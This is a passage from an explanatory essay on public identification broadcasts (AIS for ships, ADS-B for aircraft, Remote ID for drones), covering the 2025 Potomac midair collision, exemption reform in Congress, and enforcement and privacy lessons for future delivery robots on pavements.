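A fixed grid works better here too. With squares 100 metres wide, a suburban customer might share a square with about 15 other homes. The robot would also have to leave out its speed and heading, because a listener could otherwise use them to trace its path from the edge of the square. A listener could still estimate the distance to the door from the time the robot spends in the square. If the robot spends five minutes there and usually waits three minutes at the door, it probably travels for one minute each way, or about 90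 metres at 1.5 metres a second. If the customer took a minute longer than usual to come to the door, that estimate would be wrong by 45 metres, so the listener would often pick the wrong house on the first visit, but the guess would be much better after a dozen visits.

Blurring the position in this way would hardly affect the person at the wheelchair ramp, who can see where the robot is. A rough position would still reveal a copied identifier in use on the other side of town, but not whether a robot was on the ramp or 20 metres away. A group measuring blockages would therefore need a camera or an observer as well as a receiver.

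If delivery robots broadcast their exact positions, an aggregator could sell a list of every household that receives parcels from a pharmacy. Neighbours can see individual deliveries whatever the robots transmit.

### Whether a fleet deserves a person's protection

Tracking can expose company secrets. In April 2019, flight trackers noticed an Occidental Petroleum jet in Omaha, where the investor Warren Buffett lives. Within days, Buffett's company agreed to put $10 billion into Occidental's bid for a rival. Charter companies advertise anonymity as protection against this kind of risk.

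Losing a commercial advantage is a smaller harm than being stalked, and companies can reduce that harm by hiring someone else's aircraft. The case for openness is also stronger for a company that runs hundreds of machines on public pavements, because people who never agreed to share the street with them need to know whom to hold responsible. Outsiders also can't compare companies' records if every broadcast is anonymous. The operator's name should therefore be public even if the robot's identifier changes on every trip. A short, permanent operator number in the broadcast would be enough.

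Privacy protection should depend on whether a machine's movements reveal those of a particular person, not just on who owns it. A company owned Elon Musk's jet, but the jet's track showed his movements. If a disabled person owned a robot that carried their shopping and followed them everywhere, its track would likewise record that person's life. The shopping robot could use changing identifiers that only the authorities can link to its owner, while a delivery fleet could identify its operator and conceal only who its customers are.

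This would still let powerful individuals hide, since a rich person's robot or jet also reveals that person's movements. Publishing their movements after a delay is a reasonable compromise. After the Twitter ban, Sweeney started an account that posted the flights of Musk's jet 24 hours late. Its followers could still add up the fuel the jet burned and see which cities Musk visited, but a stalker relying on it would usually arrive a day late.

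## Switched-off transmitters, exemptions and enforcement

A machine that transmits nothing gives a bystander no identifier to save, check or report. Its owner may be breaking a rule, but often no rule applies, or the rule makes an exception. Each kind of silence needs a different remedy:

| Why the machine is silent | At sea | In the air | On a pavement, under a future rule | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
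| No duty covers it | A fishing boat whose country does not require AIS | A hobby drone of 0.55 pounds or less | A robot below a weight limit | Widen the duty |
| It is exempt | A ship whose captain fears pirates | A military helicopter on a sensitive flight | A police surveillance robot | Narrow the exemption and record each use |
| It is breaking the rule | A trawler hiding illegal fishing | A drone whose owner disabled the transmitter | A delivery robot whose operator wants fewer complaints | Detect and punish |

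A transmitter can also fail without anyone noticing, as happened on the helicopter in the Washington collision of January 2025.

### Fishing vessels that nobody can track publicly

The best-known figure on ships that don't broadcast AIS comes from *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The team searched satellite images from 2017 to 2021 for ships in the coastal waters where most industrial activity takes place, relying mainly on radar, which detects ships at night and through cloud. They then checked whether any vessel broadcasting AIS should have been at each ship's position when the satellite passed over. About 75 percent of the industrial fishing vessels had no AIS match, compared with 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels.

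Many of the unmatched boats, which made up three-quarters of the fishing fleet, had no duty to transmit, so they were not necessarily hiding. The SOLAS convention lets each flag country decide how far the AIS duty applies to fishing vessels. Some boats also report their positions to their own governments through closed systems that the public can't see.

The gaps still distort the public record. Asian and European waters appear to have similar amounts of fishing in AIS data, but the satellite images show about seven in ten fishing vessels in Asia and only one in ten in Europe. A robot scheme with patchy coverage would mislead people in the same way. If one delivery company's robots broadcast and its rival's didn't have to, a map of robots blocking wheelchair ramps would show only the first company's.

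Deliberate switching-off is much less common. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch and colleagues, 2022) examined long gaps in AIS tracks more than 50 nautical miles from shore between 2017 and 2019. To rule out poor reception, the team counted only gaps that began where satellites received the ship's signal well. They found more than 55,000 suspected cases of disabling, which hid up to 6 percent of fishing vessels' activity. Many were next to Argentina's waters, off West Africa and in the north-west Pacific, where illegal fishing is a known concern, but some captains were probably protecting trade secrets or avoiding pirates.

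The two percentages describe different waters and different groups of ships, so they can't simply be added. But a rough combination shows that vessels that don't broadcast at all are a bigger problem than those that hide some of their activity. Of 100 industrial fishing vessels, about 75 would not be broadcasting. If the other 25 hid 6 percent of their activity, that would equal one or two more vessels not broadcasting.

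Kroodsma and colleagues found in 2025 that AIS use had grown greatly without a widespread increase in vessels disabling it. This is encouraging for robots because it suggests that wider requirements need not lead owners to fit the equipment and then turn it off. However, fishing crews have more to gain from being visible than robot operators do.

Governments can punish a ship for switching off its transmitter only if the ship was required to transmit. EU rules require fishing vessels longer than 15 metres to carry AIS and keep it on, with an exception for safety, and Spain has fined 25 vessels for switching it off.

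### The helicopter over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out, and the jet had no ADS-B In equipment to receive it.

The helicopter was sending no ADS-B signal, for two separate reasons. The flight was exempt because the Defense Department considered its route sensitive, and its equipment was also set up wrongly. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the transponder's ADS-B transmission function was off and its time source was incorrect. The board's chair, Homendy (2026), says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that there was no record of any ADS-B signal from this helicopter after the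 Army installed the transponder in April 2023.

About eight minutes before the collision, the crew selected a transponder mode that should have started the broadcast, even though Army procedure prohibited changing modes in flight. Homendy thinks they probably wanted controllers and other aircraft to see them. The broadcast never started, and the crew presumably didn't know. A faulty solder joint also caused the transponder to send the wrong aircraft address.

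Nobody had noticed the fault for about 21 months. The Army's check after installation missed it, and there was no regular inspection afterwards. The exemption probably made the fault harder to notice, because nobody expected this helicopter to broadcast. If an airliner stopped broadcasting, controllers or hobbyists would notice. An exempt police robot could develop the same hidden fault, so its operator should test the transmitter at the depot before each trip, even if it will be off on the street.

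The missing broadcast did not cause the collision, according to the NTSB. Controllers could already see the helicopter on radar, and the jet could not have received the signal. The board put most of the blame on a helicopter route directly beneath an approach path, years of close encounters that the FAA failed to act on, and an overloaded controller (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

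A broadcast that the jet could receive might still have prevented the collision. The jet's collision-warning system, TCAS, announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, but the spoken alert gave no direction. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. In an NTSB simulation, a system using ADS-B In gave alerts 59 and 35 seconds before impact, both with the helicopter's direction, height and distance.

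Homendy has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had had ADS-B In, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The board formally found only that better information could have enabled the crew to act earlier. This finding fits the evidence better, because the simulation measured when the alerts would have sounded and could not show what the pilots would have done.

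Carrying a receiver isn't always enough either. The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could display aircraft broadcasting ADS-B, and in another simulation the app produced an alert 48 seconds before impact. But the pilots were flying low at night with night-vision goggles, the tablets were probably strapped to their thighs, and the alert sound did not reach their helmets. A pedestrian with a phone in their pocket could similarly miss an alert about an approaching robot.

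### Who decides when a flight is sensitive

The original ADS-B rule required every equipped aircraft to transmit at all times. The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) let federal, state and local government aircraft turn off their transmissions during sensitive operations. The FAA warned against routine use of this exemption but left each agency to decide whether a mission qualified. Senator Maria Cantwell quoted the rule's wording on this point, that the FAA "will defer to each agency", in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

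The exemption became routine around Washington. According to a 2023 Defense Department statement cited by Cantwell (AIN, 2025), one Army and one Marine helicopter unit there flew all their missions without ADS-B Out. AIN's *NTSB Hearing* (2025), which covers a hearing on the collision, instead reports that the Army battalion had ADS-B Out switched on for about 20 percent of its flights. Even fewer flights may have been visible, because most of the battalion's helicopters of this type had the same wrong time setting.

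The missing broadcasts mainly affected other pilots. A former manager of the airport's control tower told the hearing that they made no difference to controllers, who had radar. Rick Dressler, who manages a base for medical helicopters, said their absence added "an unacceptable layer of complexity and risk", because civilian helicopters in the area carry traffic displays that depend on ADS-B. The Army decided when not to broadcast but did not bear most of that risk.

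Much of the Army's flying without ADS-B Out was also avoidable. Crews had been combining ordinary training with practice landings at secret sites and leaving the transmitter off for the whole flight. After the collision, the Army began flying the two separately, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so that only the practice landings need the exemption.

### From two bills to one agreement

Congress first moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, the annual defence bill included a provision allowing waivers for military flights near Washington. Homendy objected that it would not require training aircraft to use ADS-B Out (AIN's *Critics*, 2025), but the provision became law.

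That same month, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would repeal it. The Senate's text, U.S. Senate's *Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform Act*, attacks routine use of the exemption in several ways:

- **Definition:** routine flights, unclassified flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying officials below cabinet rank, other than the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would not count as sensitive.
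- **Notice:** the agency would have to tell air traffic control when an aircraft was flying silently.
- **Records:** every three months, each agency would list its silent flights, with the place, time, duration and type of mission. Classified details would go in a separate annex.
- **Warning threshold:** if an agency used the exemption five or more times in a month, the FAA would have to notify Congress.
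- **Audits:** an inspector general would check the FAA's oversight every year.

The Pentagon had endorsed the bill in December but withdrew its support on 24 February 2026, the day of the House vote, citing costs and operational security. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, objected that the FAA would gain authority over when military aircraft had to broadcast on unencrypted channels that adversaries could read. The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026).

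Rogers's point about the channel is valid, but it is a weak reason to hide a pilot's annual test on an ordinary route, even if it is a good one for hiding a rehearsal for evacuating the government. The sponsors also pointed out that the bill already contained language, negotiated at the Pentagon's request, to protect classified flights.

The House's own bill, the ALERT Act, gave the military more say. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the bill would have required ADS-B Out on military helicopters in the capital region, but left many details to a new agreement between the defence and transport departments. It would also have repealed the December 2025 waiver. Homendy had called the first version "watered down", but the NTSB said the version the House passed in April addressed the problems its investigation had found.

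Negotiators from both chambers announced an agreement in principle on 17 November, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). Agreement on the military provisions took until 7 December. The final text keeps the ROTOR Act's name and central idea. Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) states that routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify for the exemption and the FAA would have a year to revise its regulations. The GAO would compare use of the exemption before and after the change. Most aircraft that must broadcast would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031.

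IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) reported on 8 December that Congress had not yet passed the agreement into law. Supporters expected to attach the bill to a year-end package, possibly the one that funds the government.

A city that lets police robots switch off their identification broadcasts could adopt the reporting rules without waiting for Congress. The police would record the start, end and reason for each trip made without broadcasting, and the city would publish monthly totals after a delay. A department that claimed the exemption for every trip would then have to explain why. The department should not decide alone what counts as sensitive, because it benefits from the secrecy while other people on the pavement bear the risk.

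### Remote ID in its first years

A few days before Remote ID became compulsory for US drone operators in September 2023, the FAA announced that it would delay enforcement until 16 March 2024. Add-on modules were in short supply, and the agency had not yet approved many of the sites where drones may fly without them. The delay was fair to owners who couldn't buy a module, but it also meant that operators could break the rule with little risk for the first six months.

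Even away from those sites, hobbyists do not need Remote ID for drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) or less. Manufacturers design drones to stay within such limits. DJI sells popular models that weigh 249 grams, and it made a 199-gram version of one for Japan when the limit there was 200 grams (it is now 100). If a city exempted robots under 50 kilograms, it could expect manufacturers to build many just under that weight. A limit based on where a machine operates would be harder to design around.

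There seems to be no reliable national estimate of how many American drones comply with Remote ID rules. Remote ID receivers cannot provide one because they detect only the drones that transmit. Researchers would need a second sensor, such as radar, to count every drone in an area. They would then have to exclude small drones that are exempt from broadcasting, which is difficult because radar cannot easily tell a 240-gram drone from a 260-gram one.

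The FAA can fine drone operators up to $75,000 per violation and can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate, but it has fined few people. In 2024 it announced proposed penalties totalling $341,413 against 27 people for breaking drone rules between October 2022 and June 2024. Most of that period came before Remote ID enforcement began, so the total reflects enforcement of drone rules in general.

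That is about $12,600 per person, but the average across all offenders could be much lower. The FAA had estimated the US fleet at 2.4 million drones. If only 1 percent of them were flown in violation of a rule in those 21 months, there were 24,000 offenders, and the average penalty per offender was about $14, less than the price of even a cheap Remote ID module.

Penalties near stadiums are also weak evidence about compliance with Remote ID, because flying over a match in a no-drone zone, such as those for the 2026 World Cup, is illegal whether or not the drone is broadcasting. A count of fines or seized drones would measure compliance only if it recorded which drones were required to broadcast but weren't.

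### When silence pays

An operator who thinks only about money will keep the transmitter on if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from silence, all for the same period.

Suppose a company runs 200 delivery robots in a city that charges pavement fees based on the robots' broadcasts. Switching off a robot's transmitter saves the company $40 a month, of which $30 is fees and $10 is complaints and claims that nobody can trace to the company. Inspectors have a 1 percent chance of catching any given silent robot in a month, and the fine is $500.

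The expected fine is 0.01 × $500 = $5 a month, one-eighth of what an operator gains by switching the transmitter off. To change that, the city could raise the fine above $4,000 or catch more than 8 percent of silent robots each month. The second option needs more inspectors, but it is probably better, because research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the size of the punishment.

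The city could also make the penalty apply to the whole fleet. If each robot earns $30 a day in profit, suspending the company's permit for a week costs it 200 × $30 × 7 = $42,000. The table assumes that inspectors catch each robot independently and that one catch is enough for a suspension:

| What the company does | Gain per month | Chance that inspectors catch at least one | Expected cost of $500 fines | Expected cost of suspension |
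|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silences 5 robots | $200 | 5% | $25 | about $2,060 |
| Silences all 200 | $8,000 | 87% | $1,000 | about $36,400 |

If fines are the only penalty, the company gains financially by not transmitting in both cases. Adding a suspension removes that gain without the city hiring more inspectors. But it would be unfair to stop 200 robots because one antenna had broken. The city could give the company a day to repair a first fault, and suspend the permit only for deliberate or repeated failures to transmit.

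But if a robot badly injures somebody and the company could avoid a $100,000 claim by making it untraceable, a $42,000 suspension would not deter the company, even if discovery were certain. The penalty for making a robot untraceable after an accident therefore has to be much higher than the penalty for failing to transmit at other times, as it is for drivers who leave the scene of a crash. Making robots unable to move without a working transmitter would be safer still. US rules already require something similar of drones with built-in Remote ID, which must test it at start-up and prevent take-off if it isn't working.

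### Spotting a silent machine

At sea, investigators compare satellite images with AIS broadcasts, as Paolo and colleagues did. Some satellites can also detect the radio pulses from a ship's navigation radar, which many crews leave on when they turn off AIS. An image usually shows only that a ship of a certain size was there. To name the ship, investigators may need a patrol aircraft, a photograph from port or an AIS track that stops nearby and resumes later.

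Radar finds aircraft that do not broadcast ADS-B, and a working transponder also replies to radar with a code, an altitude or an address. Small drones are harder to find because they reflect little radar energy, fly low and can look like birds. Police often use receivers that pick up the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone flying a stored route may have no such link. These receivers will probably become less useful as more drones fly themselves.

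Spotting a pavement robot that isn't broadcasting takes much less equipment. An inspector who can see a robot but finds no matching signal on a phone has good reason to look closer. The robot moves at walking pace, so the inspector can read its unit number or stop it.

A city could automate part of this by placing a camera beside a receiver and flagging robots that pass without a detected broadcast. Suppose 1,000 robots pass, 10 of them are not broadcasting, and the receiver misses 2 percent of the other 990 because of interference or parked vans. The system will flag about 30 robots, but about 20 of them will have been broadcasting properly, so issuing fines for all 30 would mostly punish honest operators.

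Repeated checks would largely solve this. If the misses are independent, the chance that a receiver misses the same properly transmitting robot three times in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A weak antenna would make repeated misses more likely, but the operator would need to repair it anyway. The camera also has to read the robot's number, so somebody would still have to stop a robot that isn't transmitting and has no markings.

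### Controls that work without spotting anyone

Regulators can catch some transmission failures before a machine goes out. After the collision, the NTSB recommended that the military check at least once a year that every aircraft has the correct ADS-B settings, transmits, and sends the right address. That check would have found both faults on the helicopter. An inspector could do it in a hangar, or at the depot for robots.

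A government can require manufacturers to build in the transmitter and link it to the motors before sale, so that fitting one is not left to customers. The US drone rule works partly this way. Such requirements cover new machines quickly but not those that people already own.

Insurance can make it expensive to switch off a transmitter, even without a fine. Some shipping lenders and insurers already write conditions about AIS into their contracts. A robot insurer could charge more for a fleet with unexplained gaps in its signals. It should not be able to refuse to pay a victim because the robot wasn't transmitting, since that would punish the victim rather than the operator. A better rule would have the insurer pay the victim and then recover the money from the operator.

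A city can use permits to compare broadcasts with records that exist for other reasons. Each month it could choose 50 deliveries at random from the records of restaurants and shops rather than the operator's, because a dishonest operator could leave out silent trips. It could then ask the operator for the robot's sealed log of each trip and check it against any broadcasts that receivers picked up. If 5 percent of trips were silent, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were silent, the chance would fall to 39 percent, but monthly audits would give the city more chances to find one.

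All these controls work best on companies that need customers, insurance and permission to operate. They would do little about somebody who builds a robot at home or removes the transmitter from a second-hand one. A city would still depend on someone noticing that such a robot isn't transmitting and being able to stop it.
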